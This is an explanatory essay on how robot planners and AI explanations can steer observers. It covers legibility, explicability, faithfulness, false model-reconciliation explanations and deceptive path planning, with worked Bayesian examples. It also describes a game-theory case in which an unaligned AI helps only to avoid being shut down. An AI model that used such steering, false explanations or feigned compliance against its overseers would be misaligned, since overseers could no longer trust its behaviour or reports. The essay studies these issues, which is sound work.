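# How Systems Made Easy to Read Can Steer People to False Conclusions

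## How people draw conclusions from what a system does

People who work alongside a robot or a computer program rarely see how it reaches its decisions. They watch what it does, or read the explanation that comes with its answer, and infer the rest. Researchers in robotics and automated planning (the branch of AI that computes sequences of actions to reach a goal) have tried to make this easier by designing machines to choose actions that let people tell what the machine is doing and why.

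Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2021), in *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, use the example of an office robot that fetches and delivers things and empties trash cans. It moves across a grid of square cells, going down, left or right but never up, and never enters the same cell twice. The floor manager must make sure it works properly. From watching it before, she thinks it is bringing either coffee or mail to a certain room, though she knows it may have an errand she has not thought of. The robot is in fact delivering coffee, but she has only its path to judge from.

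The manager is the *observer*, the person who draws conclusions about a system from what it does or says. Her *mental model* is what she believes about the robot's goals, its abilities and how it chooses, and any of these beliefs can be wrong. *Explicability?* (Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2018), a survey of this research, describes a robot that avoids the straight route because its arm sticks out and might hit a wall. An observer who has not thought about the arm thinks the detour is pointless.

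The office robot could start along a path that is part of a shortest route for coffee and also of a shortest route for mail. This would not surprise the manager, but she could not tell which errand the robot was on. If the robot instead started along a shortest route for coffee that would make no sense for mail, she would soon conclude that the errand was coffee. The robot could also take a clumsy route that is equally bad for both errands but leaves it only one way to continue. The manager could then predict every remaining step without knowing the errand.

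These cases separate three properties that people don't distinguish in everyday speech. *Legibility* is how strongly behaviour points the observer to the system's true goal, and the coffee-only route is the most legible. *Predictability* is how well the observer can foresee the rest of the behaviour from its beginning, and the clumsy route has this advantage. *Explicability* is how well behaviour fits what the observer already expects. Both shortest routes are explicable, including the one that leaves her unsure.

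A long detour exposes a problem with this scheme. Suppose the robot, which cannot move up, goes so far down the floor that it can no longer reach the mail. Older definitions of legibility let the observer choose only among listed goals, so coffee is the only errand left, and they rank the detour as the most legible path. *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the paper, describes the scene from the manager's side. After five steps she is baffled, because the robot may be after the trash, the coffee, or something she knows nothing about. Sreedharan and colleagues therefore give the observer one more hypothesis, that none of her guesses is right. Once she can consider it, the detour is neither explicable nor legible.

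Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, first gave legibility and predictability separate mathematical definitions and argued that the two often conflict. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, explain the conflict with a robot hand that reaches for a green object near a red one. If the hand goes straight to the green object, it moves as people expect, but for a while they can't tell which object it is heading for. If it swings wide of the red object, the goal is clear early, but the motion looks odd. In both papers, "predictable" means "as expected, given the goal", which is close to what planners later called "explicable".

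Dragan and Srinivasa also explain how observers reach their conclusions, drawing on psychological research according to which people interpret behaviour as directed at goals. Someone who sees beans going into a grinder infers that the goal is coffee, and someone who knows the goal is coffee expects the beans to go into the grinder. Both inferences assume that whoever is acting will pursue the goal in a reasonably efficient way, and people extend this assumption to robots. A designer who knows this can choose movements that lead observers to infer a particular goal. Dragan and Srinivasa describe this as a step from recognising what the observer believes to "I know how to make you believe I am grasping this".

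*Steering* is choosing behaviour or words to produce a particular conclusion in the observer. A conclusion that the observer reaches because of steering is an *induced conclusion*. Neither term implies malice, and an induced conclusion may be true. In *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, Persiani and Hellström (2026) describe the robot's aim as making the observer think that the robot has a particular goal. The robot is legible if that is its real goal and misleading if it is not, and the planner needs the same model of the observer in both cases.

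### Explanations in words

Machines can also influence a person's mental model by giving that person information. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book on planning around people, treats an explanation as a way to correct a person's false beliefs about the robot. Many explanations of AI decisions are *post-hoc explanations*, which a separate process produces after the decision. Such explanations can be good in three different ways that are easy to confuse, and an invented loan refusal helps to distinguish them.

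Suppose a bank's program turns down an applicant, mainly because of the applicant's postcode. A second program then writes a letter that gives high debts as the reason. The applicant does have debts and finds the letter convincing, so its *plausibility* is high. Now suppose an auditor applies the rule "refuse if debts are high" to a thousand old applications, and the result matches the bank's decision in 940 of them because indebted people tend to live in the postcodes that count against applicants. The rule's *fidelity*, how often its predictions match the system's outputs, is then 94 percent. But the letter lacks *faithfulness*, which means reporting what actually produced the output, because debts played no part in the decision. A letter that named the postcode would have been faithful, though people might not have found it convincing.

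In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility for programs that process language, and criticize many researchers for blurring the two. Inconsistent terms add to the confusion, since some authors write "fidelity" for faithfulness and "persuasiveness" for plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg also note that much of the field assumes two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. Under that assumption, a mismatch in predictions shows that an account is unfaithful. The auditor would therefore detect the problem with the debt rule from the sixty applications it gets wrong, but the applicant could not, having only one letter about one case in which the rule and the program agree.

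An account of how a system decides can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights the words supposedly behind each of its answers. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. The highlights have nothing to do with how the system decides, but people would still do better with this system than without it, because sensible-looking highlights go with correct answers.

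Language models can also write a *reasoning trace* before their final answer. The trace is not post-hoc, since it comes first and may shape the answer, but it may still be unfaithful, meaning that it may not describe what produced the answer. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that when language models explain themselves, current training methods and most evaluations favour convincing explanations over faithful ones.

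### The claim in three steps

Planning researchers suspected early on that a machine could use these methods against the observer. In a survey section headed "Turning the Tables", Chakraborti and colleagues (preprint 2018, ICAPS planning conference 2019) observe that hiding a goal is the inverse of the legibility problem and hiding a plan is the inverse of the predictability problem. They call a machine's ability to anticipate how people will read it "dual-use". *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems* (2019) gives the example of a personal assistant that knows its user well enough to tell white lies that get the user to eat healthily.

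Sreedharan and colleagues then put the point in its sharpest form in 2021. It has three steps:

1. Measures of interpretable behaviour work through the observer's own reasoning, which they lead to a particular conclusion.
2. The behaviour counts as legible or predictable only if that conclusion is true.
3. The observer cannot tell whether it is.

The robot might one day start an errand the manager has never considered with the same steps as the coffee-only route. She would see the same cells in the same order and conclude "coffee" with the same confidence as before. A designer who knows the errand would call the path legible when the robot is getting coffee and misleading when it isn't. The manager can't tell these cases apart from the steps she sees, because the errand is what she is trying to infer.

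The paper discusses an exception to the second step, which is that explicable behaviour can confirm a false mental model. Behaviour is explicable if it fits the manager's expectations, whether or not they are correct. A robot has reason to plan for explicability mostly when those expectations are wrong, because if they were right, it could do what is best without surprising her. Sreedharan and colleagues say that one could regard explicable behaviour as a white lie, told to ease the interaction. They also describe a milder version, in which the robot considers only plans that are best for it and picks the one closest to what she expects. They call this a lie by omission, since it leaves her mistake in place.

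Jacovi and Goldberg make a point about explanations that is very similar to the third step. They argue that people cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to tell would not need the explanation. In their example, a judge reads a program's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but unfaithful explanation, and may take that explanation for the program's reasoning. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be plausible even when the model's prediction is wrong. Plausibility, like explicability, therefore does not depend on the truth.

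It is less clear how widely the third step applies. Sreedharan and colleagues assert it in a sentence, without a proof or an experiment. Their framework covers single encounters, whereas a manager who follows the robot to the end of its route sees what it delivers. It also assumes that she does not expect the robot to adapt its behaviour to her beliefs. If she did, she might discount what she sees, or read an odd path as an attempt to communicate. Jacovi and Goldberg's argument seems too strong if it means that no check is possible. The loan applicant could pay off the debts, apply again, and learn from a second refusal that the letter was wrong, without understanding the program. The two papers make plausible only the narrower claim that the observer cannot tell a true conclusion from a false one by examining just the behaviour or the explanation that produced it.

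### Steering, lying and deception

Most of this is not lying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of lying as making a statement to another person that one believes to be false, intending that person to believe it is true. A statement needs language or some other conventional sign. The office robot's path is neither, so the robot cannot lie by moving. "Lies of omission" are not lies under this definition either. Sreedharan and colleagues' labels for explicable behaviour are therefore metaphors.

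People can deceive without stating anything. They can pack a bag as if for a holiday in order to catch a thief, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) mentions feints in sport. They can also deceive by telling the truth. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend this week. She answers truthfully that he has been ill for two weeks, but doesn't mention her date with him the night before. Deception usually requires intent. Some philosophers accept that it can be inadvertent, but many do not, and use "mislead" for the wider class that includes accidents. Several also count it as deception to intentionally keep someone in a false belief that they would otherwise have given up. On that view, explicable behaviour could be deception if somebody intends it to have that effect.

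Writers on AI deal in different ways with the hard question of whether a machine can intend anything. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) sets the question aside and counts behaviour as deception if it induces false beliefs and leads to outcomes in line with the system's objectives. Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, adopt a definition that keeps the word "intentionally" but uses behaviour to determine what the system believes. Under this definition, a system deceives someone about a proposition if it intentionally brings about that person's decision, the person accepts the proposition, the proposition is false, and the system does not itself act as though it were true. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, objects to inferring deceit from outputs alone. He imagines a program that tosses one coin to decide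 whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time the program trades and denies it, which looks like deceit even though the program did not select the denial for its effect on anyone.

The idea of steering avoids part of this dispute. Shkolnikov's coin-tosser does not steer, because no outcome depends on what a reader will conclude. A planner that ranks its paths by what the manager will believe does steer, whether or not machines have intentions, and even when it leads her to the truth. A lie can also steer someone for a good cause. In a scenario from *Algorithms for the Greater Good!* (Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2018), a rescue team in a building after an earthquake takes a roundabout route, and a teammate with the old floor plan asks why. The honest answer is a list of every heap of rubble. A shorter answer, "The door on the left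 is blocked," is false but satisfies the teammate, who ends up with a true conclusion about the route and a false one about the door.

*Obfuscation* is behaviour that keeps the observer uncertain without pointing to one false conclusion. The office robot would be obfuscating if it chose a route because that route suits coffee and mail equally well. If it instead moved so as to make mail look more likely, it would be steering the manager to a false conclusion.

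In all these cases the observer is at risk, but behaviour that is easy to read can also endanger the system itself when an opponent reads it correctly. Shymanski, Nivison and Sen (2026), in *Surrogate-Augmented Deception in Reinforcement Learning (SAD-RL)*, call interpretability "a double-edged sword" for this reason. A program that defends a computer network and always answers a given threat in the same way lets attackers learn how to get around it. They therefore penalise the program during training whenever a simple model correctly predicts its actions. Because the harm here comes from the attacker's conclusions being true, the defender is protected by being harder to read, whereas the office manager needs a way to check what the robot's path has led her to believe.

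## The formal argument from robot planning

Sreedharan and colleagues claim in a single sentence that the observer cannot tell a true conclusion from a false one. Their mathematical model supports this claim better than they point out. Working through the model with small numbers also shows where the claim stops holding.

### The observer's reasoning

The manager of the office robot starts with a set of candidate models. Each is a complete account of how the robot might work, including its abilities, the costs of its actions and its goal. In the simplest case the candidates differ only in the goal, so she has a "coffee" model and a "mail" model. Before the robot moves, she gives each model a probability, called its *prior*.

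To learn from a path, she also needs an idea of how likely that path would be under each model. Sreedharan and colleagues leave room for different ideas but rely mostly on a common one, the *noisy-rational* likelihood:

P(path | model) ∝ exp(−β × cost of the path under that model)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Under this formula, the higher a path's cost, the less likely the robot is to take it. The number β (beta) sets how strongly the observer expects the robot to keep costs low. If β is 0, every path is equally likely, as though the robot moved at random. If β is very large, she expects only the lowest-cost paths. A small β can also describe an observer who has trouble telling paths of similar cost apart.

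Bayes' rule then combines the likelihood with the prior:

P(model | path so far) ∝ P(path so far | model) × prior of the model

She usually draws her conclusion before the robot has finished, so she needs the likelihood of a partial path. In the 2020 version of the paper, Sreedharan and colleagues calculate this by adding up the likelihoods of all the ways the robot could complete the path.

In an invented example with β = 1, the robot makes a slight detour whose cost is 1 unit above the minimum for a coffee run and 3 units above the minimum for a mail run. Treating the exponentials as likelihoods gives exp(−1), or about 0.37, for coffee and exp(−3), or about 0.05, for mail. If the manager thought both errands equally likely beforehand, she now assigns coffee a probability of 0.37 / (0.37 + 0.05), or about 0.88.

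This calculation uses her priors, her idea of how the robot chooses, and the path, but not the robot's actual goal. If the robot is really collecting the mail and makes the same detour, she still arrives at 0.88. The model therefore implies that she cannot tell the two cases apart.

Any reasoning from evidence can go wrong, and her 0.88 already allows for error. If the robot chose its paths in the way she assumes, she would be right about 88 times in 100 after seeing this detour. But if it picks the detour for its effect on her, 0.88 no longer measures how often she is right. If it makes the detour only on mail runs, for example, she will be wrong every time, with the same confidence as before. A legible robot also departs from her assumption, but in ways that make her right more often than she thinks.

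### Five scores from one calculation

Sreedharan and colleagues use M0 for the extra hypothesis that none of the manager's models is right. She can't say what an unforeseen errand would look like, so she treats every path as equally likely under M0. Any particular path therefore has a low likelihood under M0, and she also gives M0 a smaller prior than her other models. M0 becomes more probable only when the path is unlikely under all of those models.

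With M0 in place, the same beliefs yield all the scores:

| Score | What it measures | What the scorer must know about the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Legibility | P(true goal given the path) | its goal |
| Predictability | P(actual rest of the path given the beginning) | its remaining steps |
| Explicability | 1 − P(M0 given the path) | nothing |
| Deception | −P(true model given the path) | its model |
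| Obfuscation | entropy of the observer's beliefs | nothing |

If the candidates differ only in their goals, the deception score is the negative of the legibility score. On a coffee run, the slight detour has a legibility of 0.88. On a mail run, the same detour has a deception score of −0.12, where 0 is the highest possible. The manager's beliefs are the same in both cases, and the robot's true goal determines only which of those beliefs is scored. The same formula can measure legibility for any other property of the robot that matters to the observer, such as whether it can open doors.

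Predictability averages the probability of the robot's continuation over her models, weighting each model by how much she believes it. Suppose she is fairly sure of "coffee" after the slight detour but sees two equally good ways to continue towards the coffee. She then gives the robot's actual continuation a probability of only about 0.44, so the rest of the path can be hard to predict even after a legible beginning. A robot can also exploit her predictions by making her expect a left turn and then going right. She discovers that error at the next step, whereas a false belief about the goal can last until the robot arrives.

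Designers can also decide when the observer should reach her conclusion. The formulas give each time step a weight, and planners for legible behaviour put most of the weight on the early steps. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025) expresses legibility, explicability and predictability as rewards in a single planning framework in which the observer may see only part of what happens. In its legibility tests, this planner scores much better than one that ignores the observer.

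*Entropy* measures obfuscation. It is high when the observer spreads her belief over several models and low when she settles on one. A successful deception can therefore have very low entropy, because it leaves her sure of something false. In their 2018 survey, Chakraborti and colleagues state that a deceptive plan always obfuscates. That may be true under their older definition, which counts the goals that remain possible, but it is false when obfuscation is measured by entropy.

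### What suspicion prevents

Now suppose the manager gives M0 a prior of 0.1 and a likelihood of exp(−4) for every path, and gives coffee and mail priors of 0.45 each. The table shows her beliefs after four different beginnings, with β still at 1. "Extra cost" is the cost above the lowest-cost run for that errand, and the last column gives the entropy in bits.

| Path | Extra cost: coffee | Extra cost: mail | "Coffee" | "Mail" | M0 | Entropy |
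|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared shortest route | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.002 | 1.02 |
| Coffee-only shortest route | 0 | 6 | 0.99 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.06 |
| Slight detour | 1 | 3 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| Exaggerated detour | 6 | 10 | 0.38 | 0.01 | 0.62 | 1.01 |

M0 lowers her belief in coffee only from 0.88 to 0.87 when the robot takes the slight detour. Without M0, the exaggerated detour would be the better signal, because it fits mail so much worse than coffee that her belief in coffee would be 0.98. With M0, that belief is only 0.38, and she thinks it more likely that the robot is doing something she hasn't considered.

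"Coffee" and M0 are equally credible when 0.45 × exp(−c) = 0.1 × exp(−4), where c is the extra cost of the path on a coffee run, so c = 4 + ln 4.5, or about 5.5. At higher values of c, the observer finds M0 more credible than "coffee", however badly the path fits mail. Persiani and Hellström report from earlier work that a planner can make its plans arbitrarily legible by accepting higher costs, but this is no longer true once the observer is capable of suspicion.

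Suspicion limits honest and deceptive robots equally, since neither can make its point by exaggerating, but it doesn't protect the manager against a robot that imitates an ordinary coffee run. If the robot wants the mail but starts along the shortest route for coffee alone, she assigns "coffee" a probability of 0.99 and M0 almost none. The robot uses 6 extra units by doing this, while a robot that really wanted coffee would use none. She can't notice the difference, because the path looks wasteful only to someone who knows about the mail.

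There is some evidence that people reason with something like M0. For the 2020 paper, Sreedharan and colleagues recruited participants online, showed each of them one partial path and asked what the robot's goal was. Under older definitions of legibility, the exaggerated path is strong evidence for coffee, but 27 of the 30 participants who saw it answered that the goal was neither coffee nor mail. Of the 31 who saw an ordinary path towards the coffee, 28 named the coffee. The instructions mentioned that the robot might have other tasks, and the map included a plant and a trash bin as distractions. The result therefore shows that people can become suspicious when prompted, but there was no group without the prompts to show how suspicious they are otherwise. The study also did not include a robot that imitated the wrong errand, the case where the model predicts that suspicion fails.

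Another experiment in the same paper tested a complication that the worked example leaves out. In a full calculation, the likelihoods of all the robot's possible paths must add up to 1, so a path becomes less likely when the robot has many better ones. Participants compared two maps with equally long detours and rated how surprising each detour was. The average rating was 8.2 out of 10 on the map with more good alternatives and 7.6 on the other. The difference is in the predicted direction, but it is small and comes from 22 people (p = 0.04).

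The exaggerated detour also shows a weakness in the deception score. On a mail run, this detour scores −0.01, which makes it more "deceptive" than the slight detour at −0.12. But it has mostly made the manager doubt her own list, without convincing her of anything false about coffee, and its entropy is almost as high as that of the shared route. The score rises whenever she believes less in the truth, whatever she believes instead. To distinguish steering towards a false goal from confusion, one would also have to check how much she believes in the false goal.

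### Conforming to a false expectation

The explicability score does not depend on what is true of the robot. Behaviour scores well if any of the manager's models explains it, and it doesn't matter how many do. The 2020 paper tested this second point too. Participants reported little surprise at either a path that suited two goals or one that suited a single goal (averages of 2.2 and 1.9 on a seven-point scale). With about thirty people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

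Now suppose the robot is going to empty the trash, an errand missing from the manager's list. M0 is then the correct hypothesis, and she initially gives it a probability of 0.10. If the robot starts along the shared shortest route, her belief in M0 drops to 0.002. Nothing about the path is unusual, and she becomes almost certain that she knows what the robot does. If the robot made the exaggerated detour instead, she would give M0 a probability of 0.62. She would be more confused but closer to the truth.

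Sreedharan and colleagues use the deception score to support their description of explicable behaviour as a white lie. If the robot's true model is not among the observer's candidates, she gives it a probability of 0, so the plan gets the highest possible score. But so does every other plan, including the one that correctly makes her doubt her list of candidates. The better reason to call explicable behaviour deceptive is its effect on M0, which the score does not measure.

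Whether the lie is "white" depends on what the manager does with her false belief. Her job is to check that the robot works properly, so if it has a fault and chooses its paths to keep her from noticing, it is hiding what she is there to find. *(How) Can AI Bots Lie?* (Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2019) gives a playful example. A robot that should photograph a swimming pool in a damaged building climbs over rubble and hurts its feet, because its supervisor expects it to take the direct route. He learns about the rubble only much later, when he demands the truth. In a darker variant, the robot wanted to relax by the pool anyway, and its plan is "explicable for the wrong reasons".

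The milder version, in which the robot picks whichever of its optimal plans the manager most expects, is harder to judge. The robot gives up nothing, and it might have chosen the same plan by chance. But a robot that ignored her expectations would sometimes pick a different optimal plan, which might show her that she was wrong. The planner removes these accidental corrections. "Lie by omission" describes this well enough, but it suggests that her beliefs stay the same, whereas in the model each expected step makes her surer of her list.

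The term "lie of omission" also has different meanings in different papers. *Planning for Attacker Entrapment in Adversarial Settings* (2023) distinguishes showing something false from hiding something true, and counts a lie of omission as hiding. Its example is a defender who lets an intruder go on believing that nobody controls the computer network. Chakraborti and Kambhampati use the term for a false statement that denies something real, such as "there is no door", which in ordinary language is a lie.

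### Corrections that need not be true

A robot that can talk doesn't have to act as an observer expects, because it can do what is best and then change what she believes. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) works out how a planner could choose what to tell her. It represents the robot's model and the human's model as two lists of facts about the starting situation, the goal, and what each action requires, causes and costs. The planner looks for changes to the human's list that make the robot's plan the best one according to her list too. The plan then counts as explained, because she can think of no better alternative.

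In their example, a robot must tuck in its arm and crouch before it moves, or it may topple over. The human knows neither rule and finds the tucking pointless. Telling her that moving requires a tucked arm is enough to explain it. She still does not know that the robot also has to crouch, or that tucking the arm makes it crouch. The planner leaves these gaps because it is designed to find the shortest sufficient explanation. It could give her every difference between the lists, but in a realistic task that would be far too much to take in.

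One restriction on the search is that every change must bring the human's model closer to the robot's. The explanation may be incomplete, but everything in it is true according to the robot's model. Chakraborti and Kambhampati consider what happens without that restriction. The supervisor in the damaged building asks why the robot is taking a roundabout route when the plan shows direct paths to the pool. The true explanation needs at least two facts, one for each heap of rubble that blocks a better route. Without the restriction, the robot can falsely reply that there is no door between it and the pool, or that rubble blocks the door. Either falsehood is enough on its own, and the supervisor answers "I see", as he does when given the true explanation.

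The listener checks an explanation by looking for a better plan, given what he has heard. A false explanation passes this check because the planner has built it to pass. Chakraborti and Kambhampati also drop the requirement that the plan be good in the robot's own model. The planner can then justify any plan, even a lazy or harmful one, as long as it finds facts that make the plan look best to the listener.

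A true statement can also mislead people about how the robot decided. *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?*, by Chakraborti and Kambhampati, uses the same kind of building. In its example, the robot could explain its route by saying that the left and right parts of the floor are not connected in the upper area. This is accurate and shorter than a list of rubble, but the planner never reasoned at that level. A teammate who went to check would find nothing wrong with the explanation, even though it does not reflect how the planner chose the route.

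Lying gives the planner more possibilities to search. When every correction has to be true, it searches only among the differences between the two models. If each model contains 20 facts and they differ in 5, there are 32 possible sets of corrections. If corrections may be false, Chakraborti and Kambhampati put the upper limit at 2 to the power of 40, about a trillion. They conclude that telling the truth is computationally easier. This is not a reliable safeguard, because a planner does not need to search through every possible lie. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* suggests limiting lies to those that deny existing facts, or using a large language model to invent believable new ones.

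The book also has a more practical worry about well-meant lies. A robot may lie because its information seems better than its human partner's, when a faulty sensor or an oversight has made that information wrong. The partner will then probably judge it more harshly than a robot that made an honest error. The truthful explanation can also prove incomplete. In the swimming pool story, the supervisor later notices that a collapsed wall has opened another way in, and the robot has to add that this way is blocked too, but this only extends what he already knows. If he walked up to the door the robot had called blocked and found it clear, he would have reason to doubt everything else it had told him.

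Subbarao Kambhampati, an author of several of these papers, sees a direct connection between explaining and lying. *When is it OK for AI to lie?* (ASU News, 2019) quotes him as saying, "once I have a mental model of you, I can manipulate it".

### When the observer can find out

*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* contains a result that limits the claim. It applies to an observer who knows exactly how the robot works, has the true goal on her list of possible goals, and rules out a goal only when what she has seen makes it impossible. The real state of the world is always among the states she still considers possible, so if only one goal remains at the end of the plan, it is the true one, even if she cannot see it.

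The office manager can be steered because she assumes that the robot takes efficient paths. She treats an inefficient path to a goal as evidence against that goal, even though the robot could still reach it. This gives her an answer early, while the stricter observer may still have several possible goals at the end. She could not simply adopt the stricter method, because she does not know that her list of possible goals is complete.

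Deception through movement is also temporary. According to *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (2021), Masters and Sardina showed that every path has a last deceptive point, after which the real goal is always the most likely one. Around each goal is an area where further deception isn't worth the effort, and the robot should head straight for its target. An observer who sees the whole path will therefore learn the truth, though perhaps too late to act on it. A false explanation has no such point, so the supervisor could go on believing indefinitely that the door is blocked.

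#### Repeated encounters

Sreedharan and colleagues model a single encounter, but they suggest that for legibility the observer could carry her beliefs over from one encounter to the next. Repetition alone does not help her. If she thinks the robot has the same errand every day and sees the slight detour twice without learning where it leads, her belief that the errand is coffee rises from 0.87 to 0.98, whether or not it is true. Sreedharan and colleagues also mention a hypothesis that people are less surprised when they see the same odd behaviour again. That would weaken the suspicion that protects them from exaggerated signals.

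*Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that deception can stop working when the observer gets feedback. The paper's simulations used large grids with five possible goals, and the observer was a neural network first trained on honest paths. In each of 400 rounds, the observer saw roughly the first half of a path and guessed the goal, then received the full path and the true goal and adjusted itself. A planner with a largely fixed style of deception fooled it at first, but the observer soon learned the pattern and identified the goal early on.

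Cao and colleagues then built a planner that anticipates how the observer will learn and keeps changing the robot's paths. It outperformed the other methods throughout, but its routes were slightly longer. In a further test, simulated pirates chased the robot towards whichever goal the observer thought most likely. They caught it more often as the observer gained experience, even with the adaptive planner, though the capture rate rose more slowly than with the other methods.

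In these simulations, the observer learned the true goal after every round, and the robot learned what the observer had guessed. Such feedback is often missing in practice. A manager who sees what the robot delivers gets feedback similar to the simulated observer's, but someone who reads explanations of decisions and never learns the real reasons has nothing to correct a mistaken belief with.

#### Knowledge of the observer

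All these methods need accurate information about how the observer thinks. The 2017 work on explanations assumes that the planner has the human's model, written in the same language as its own, although Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledge that a real system would have to learn it. In the example, with M0 left aside, the robot might plan its slight detour for a manager with β = 1 when her actual β is 0.2 because she is bad at comparing path lengths. Her belief in coffee would then reach only 0.60 instead of 0.88. This error hurts honest and deceptive robots equally.

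What the observer can perceive matters as much as how she reasons. In an example from *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, there are two packages at factory A and two at factory B, and a truck must deliver two of the four. A friendly observer can tell which factory each package came from, but an adversary cannot. When the truck loads both packages at A, the friend knows which ones it will deliver, while the adversary still has to consider all six possible pairs. Planning this requires knowing what each observer can see.

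An observer with access to the planner can also run it with each candidate goal and check which one reproduces the behaviour she saw. The book shows that this defeats simple obfuscation and describes a defence. The planner picks a decoy at random from a set of k goals that includes the true one, and produces behaviour that fits them all. If the goals are independent, even an adversary with unlimited computing power then identifies the true goal with probability at most 1/k. The defence keeps the observer uncertain but does not lead her to a particular false goal.

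Finally, the model assumes that the manager does not expect the robot to take her beliefs into account. If she did, she would have to reason about what the robot thinks she will conclude. *Deceptive Path Planning* (2025) criticises earlier work for treating deception as a one-sided problem, in which the deceiver knows how an unsuspecting observer reasons. It uses game theory to study how a robot should move without that knowledge, and how an observer should interpret movements that may be deceptive.

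## What communication theory adds about senders with their own aims

In the planners' model, the office manager does not expect the robot to take her beliefs into account. Economists, biologists and philosophers of language have studied receivers who do consider that a sender may have its own aims.

Suppose the manager deals with a large fleet of robots, and half of their errands are for coffee and half for mail. A share q of the robots signal the opposite of their goal, and the rest signal truthfully. A signal for coffee is then right with probability 1 − q. If q is 0.1, the signal is right nine times in ten. If q is 0.5, it carries no information. Above 0.5, it becomes useful again, because she can assume the opposite of what it says. If q is 0.9, for example, a robot that signals coffee is going for mail nine times in ten.

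This only works if she knows q. If she thinks q is 0.1 when it is 0.4, she will be 90 percent sure of conclusions that are right 60 percent of the time. She can't detect the mistake from any single signal, so she would have to keep a record of where the robots ended up.

The calculation also treats q as a fixed defect of the fleet. A sender with its own aims will send whatever signal gets the response it wants, so q depends on how the manager responds. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022) give an example in *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*. An AI system is equally likely to be aligned with a human's preferences or not, and only the system knows which. It chooses whether to help people, and the human then decides whether to shut it down. An aligned system gains 1 point by helping and loses 1 by not helping, and an unaligned system does the reverse. Both gain 10 points if they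 stay on and lose 10 if the human shuts them down.

If each system did what it liked best, the human could shut down the unhelpful ones. But when the human will do that, an unaligned system gets 9 points by helping and −9 by not helping. It therefore helps, and the human can no longer learn anything from its helpfulness. The human still correctly believes that the system is equally likely to be aligned or unaligned. Ward and colleagues still say that the system has an incentive to deceive, because the human would act differently if they could see which kind it was. By that definition, a system can have an incentive to deceive someone who ends up with no false beliefs.

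### Messages that cost nothing

An unaligned system has to give something up to help, but talking usually requires no sacrifice. Economists call communication *cheap talk* when sender and receiver care only about what a message conveys, so that lying carries no penalty in itself and nobody can punish it afterwards. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much such messages can convey when the two sides want similar but not identical things.

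To see how their model works, suppose a delivery robot reports how urgent its errand is on a scale from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely, and a manager decides how much priority it gets in the queue for the lift. She wants the priority to equal the urgency, but the robot's designers work for the mail room and built it to seek a priority 0.1 higher than the urgency. If the manager believed its figures, a robot with an urgency of 0.3 would report 0.4, and she would overestimate the urgency of nearly every errand by 0.1. If she learned to subtract 0.1, the robot would do better to report 0.5. Each correction gives the robot a reason to inflate its reports further, so the manager can't rely on exact figures.

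The robot has no reason to lie if its report is cruder. Suppose it says only "below 0.3" or "0.3 and above". The manager assumes the urgency is in the middle of the reported range and sets the priority at 0.15 or 0.65. A robot with an urgency of 0.2 wants a priority of 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it tells the truth. At an urgency of exactly 0.3, the robot wants 0.4, which is midway between the two priorities, so it gains nothing by switching reports. This is an *equilibrium*, a pair of habits in which neither side can do better by changing only its own.

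Crawford and Sobel showed that in every equilibrium of their model, the sender divides the scale into ranges and reveals only which range applies. Calculations based on Wolitzky's lecture notes *Cheap Talk* (2024) show that each range in the example must be wider than the one below it by four times the bias. With a bias of 0.01, the robot can distinguish up to seven ranges. With 0.05 it can distinguish up to three, with 0.1 only two, and from 0.25 upwards its reports convey nothing. In a *Corrigendum* to the paper, Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected mistakes in the proof that such equilibria exist, but the theorem stands.

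A manager who understands the robot's bias therefore remains uncertain, but she does not come to believe anything false. In the planners' terms, this is closer to obfuscation than to deception. The robot is also worse off. If its loss is the squared gap between the priority it aims for and the priority it gets, its average loss from the two-range report is 0.041. The loss would be 0.01 if the robot could bind itself to report exact figures truthfully and the manager knew this. Crawford (1998), in *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk*, notes that senders can lose in this way because they cannot commit to telling the truth.

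Communication can fail even when both sides want exactly the same thing. Crawford points out that there is always a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the manager ignores every message and the robot therefore has no reason to make its messages informative. She is right to ignore them because they tell her nothing.

The rule that diverging interests reduce information also holds only when there is a single quantity to report. In Wolitzky's example, a seller has two goods and wants the buyer to take either one. The seller's advice to buy something would be worthless, but the seller has no reason to lie about which good is better, and saying so raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, the manager could learn a good deal from a biased robot by asking it about matters its bias doesn't affect.

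### A test designed to persuade

The mail-room robot would gain if it could commit to telling the truth. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) study a sender that can commit to any communication policy and a receiver that knows which policy the sender chose. The sender's best policy is often only partly informative.

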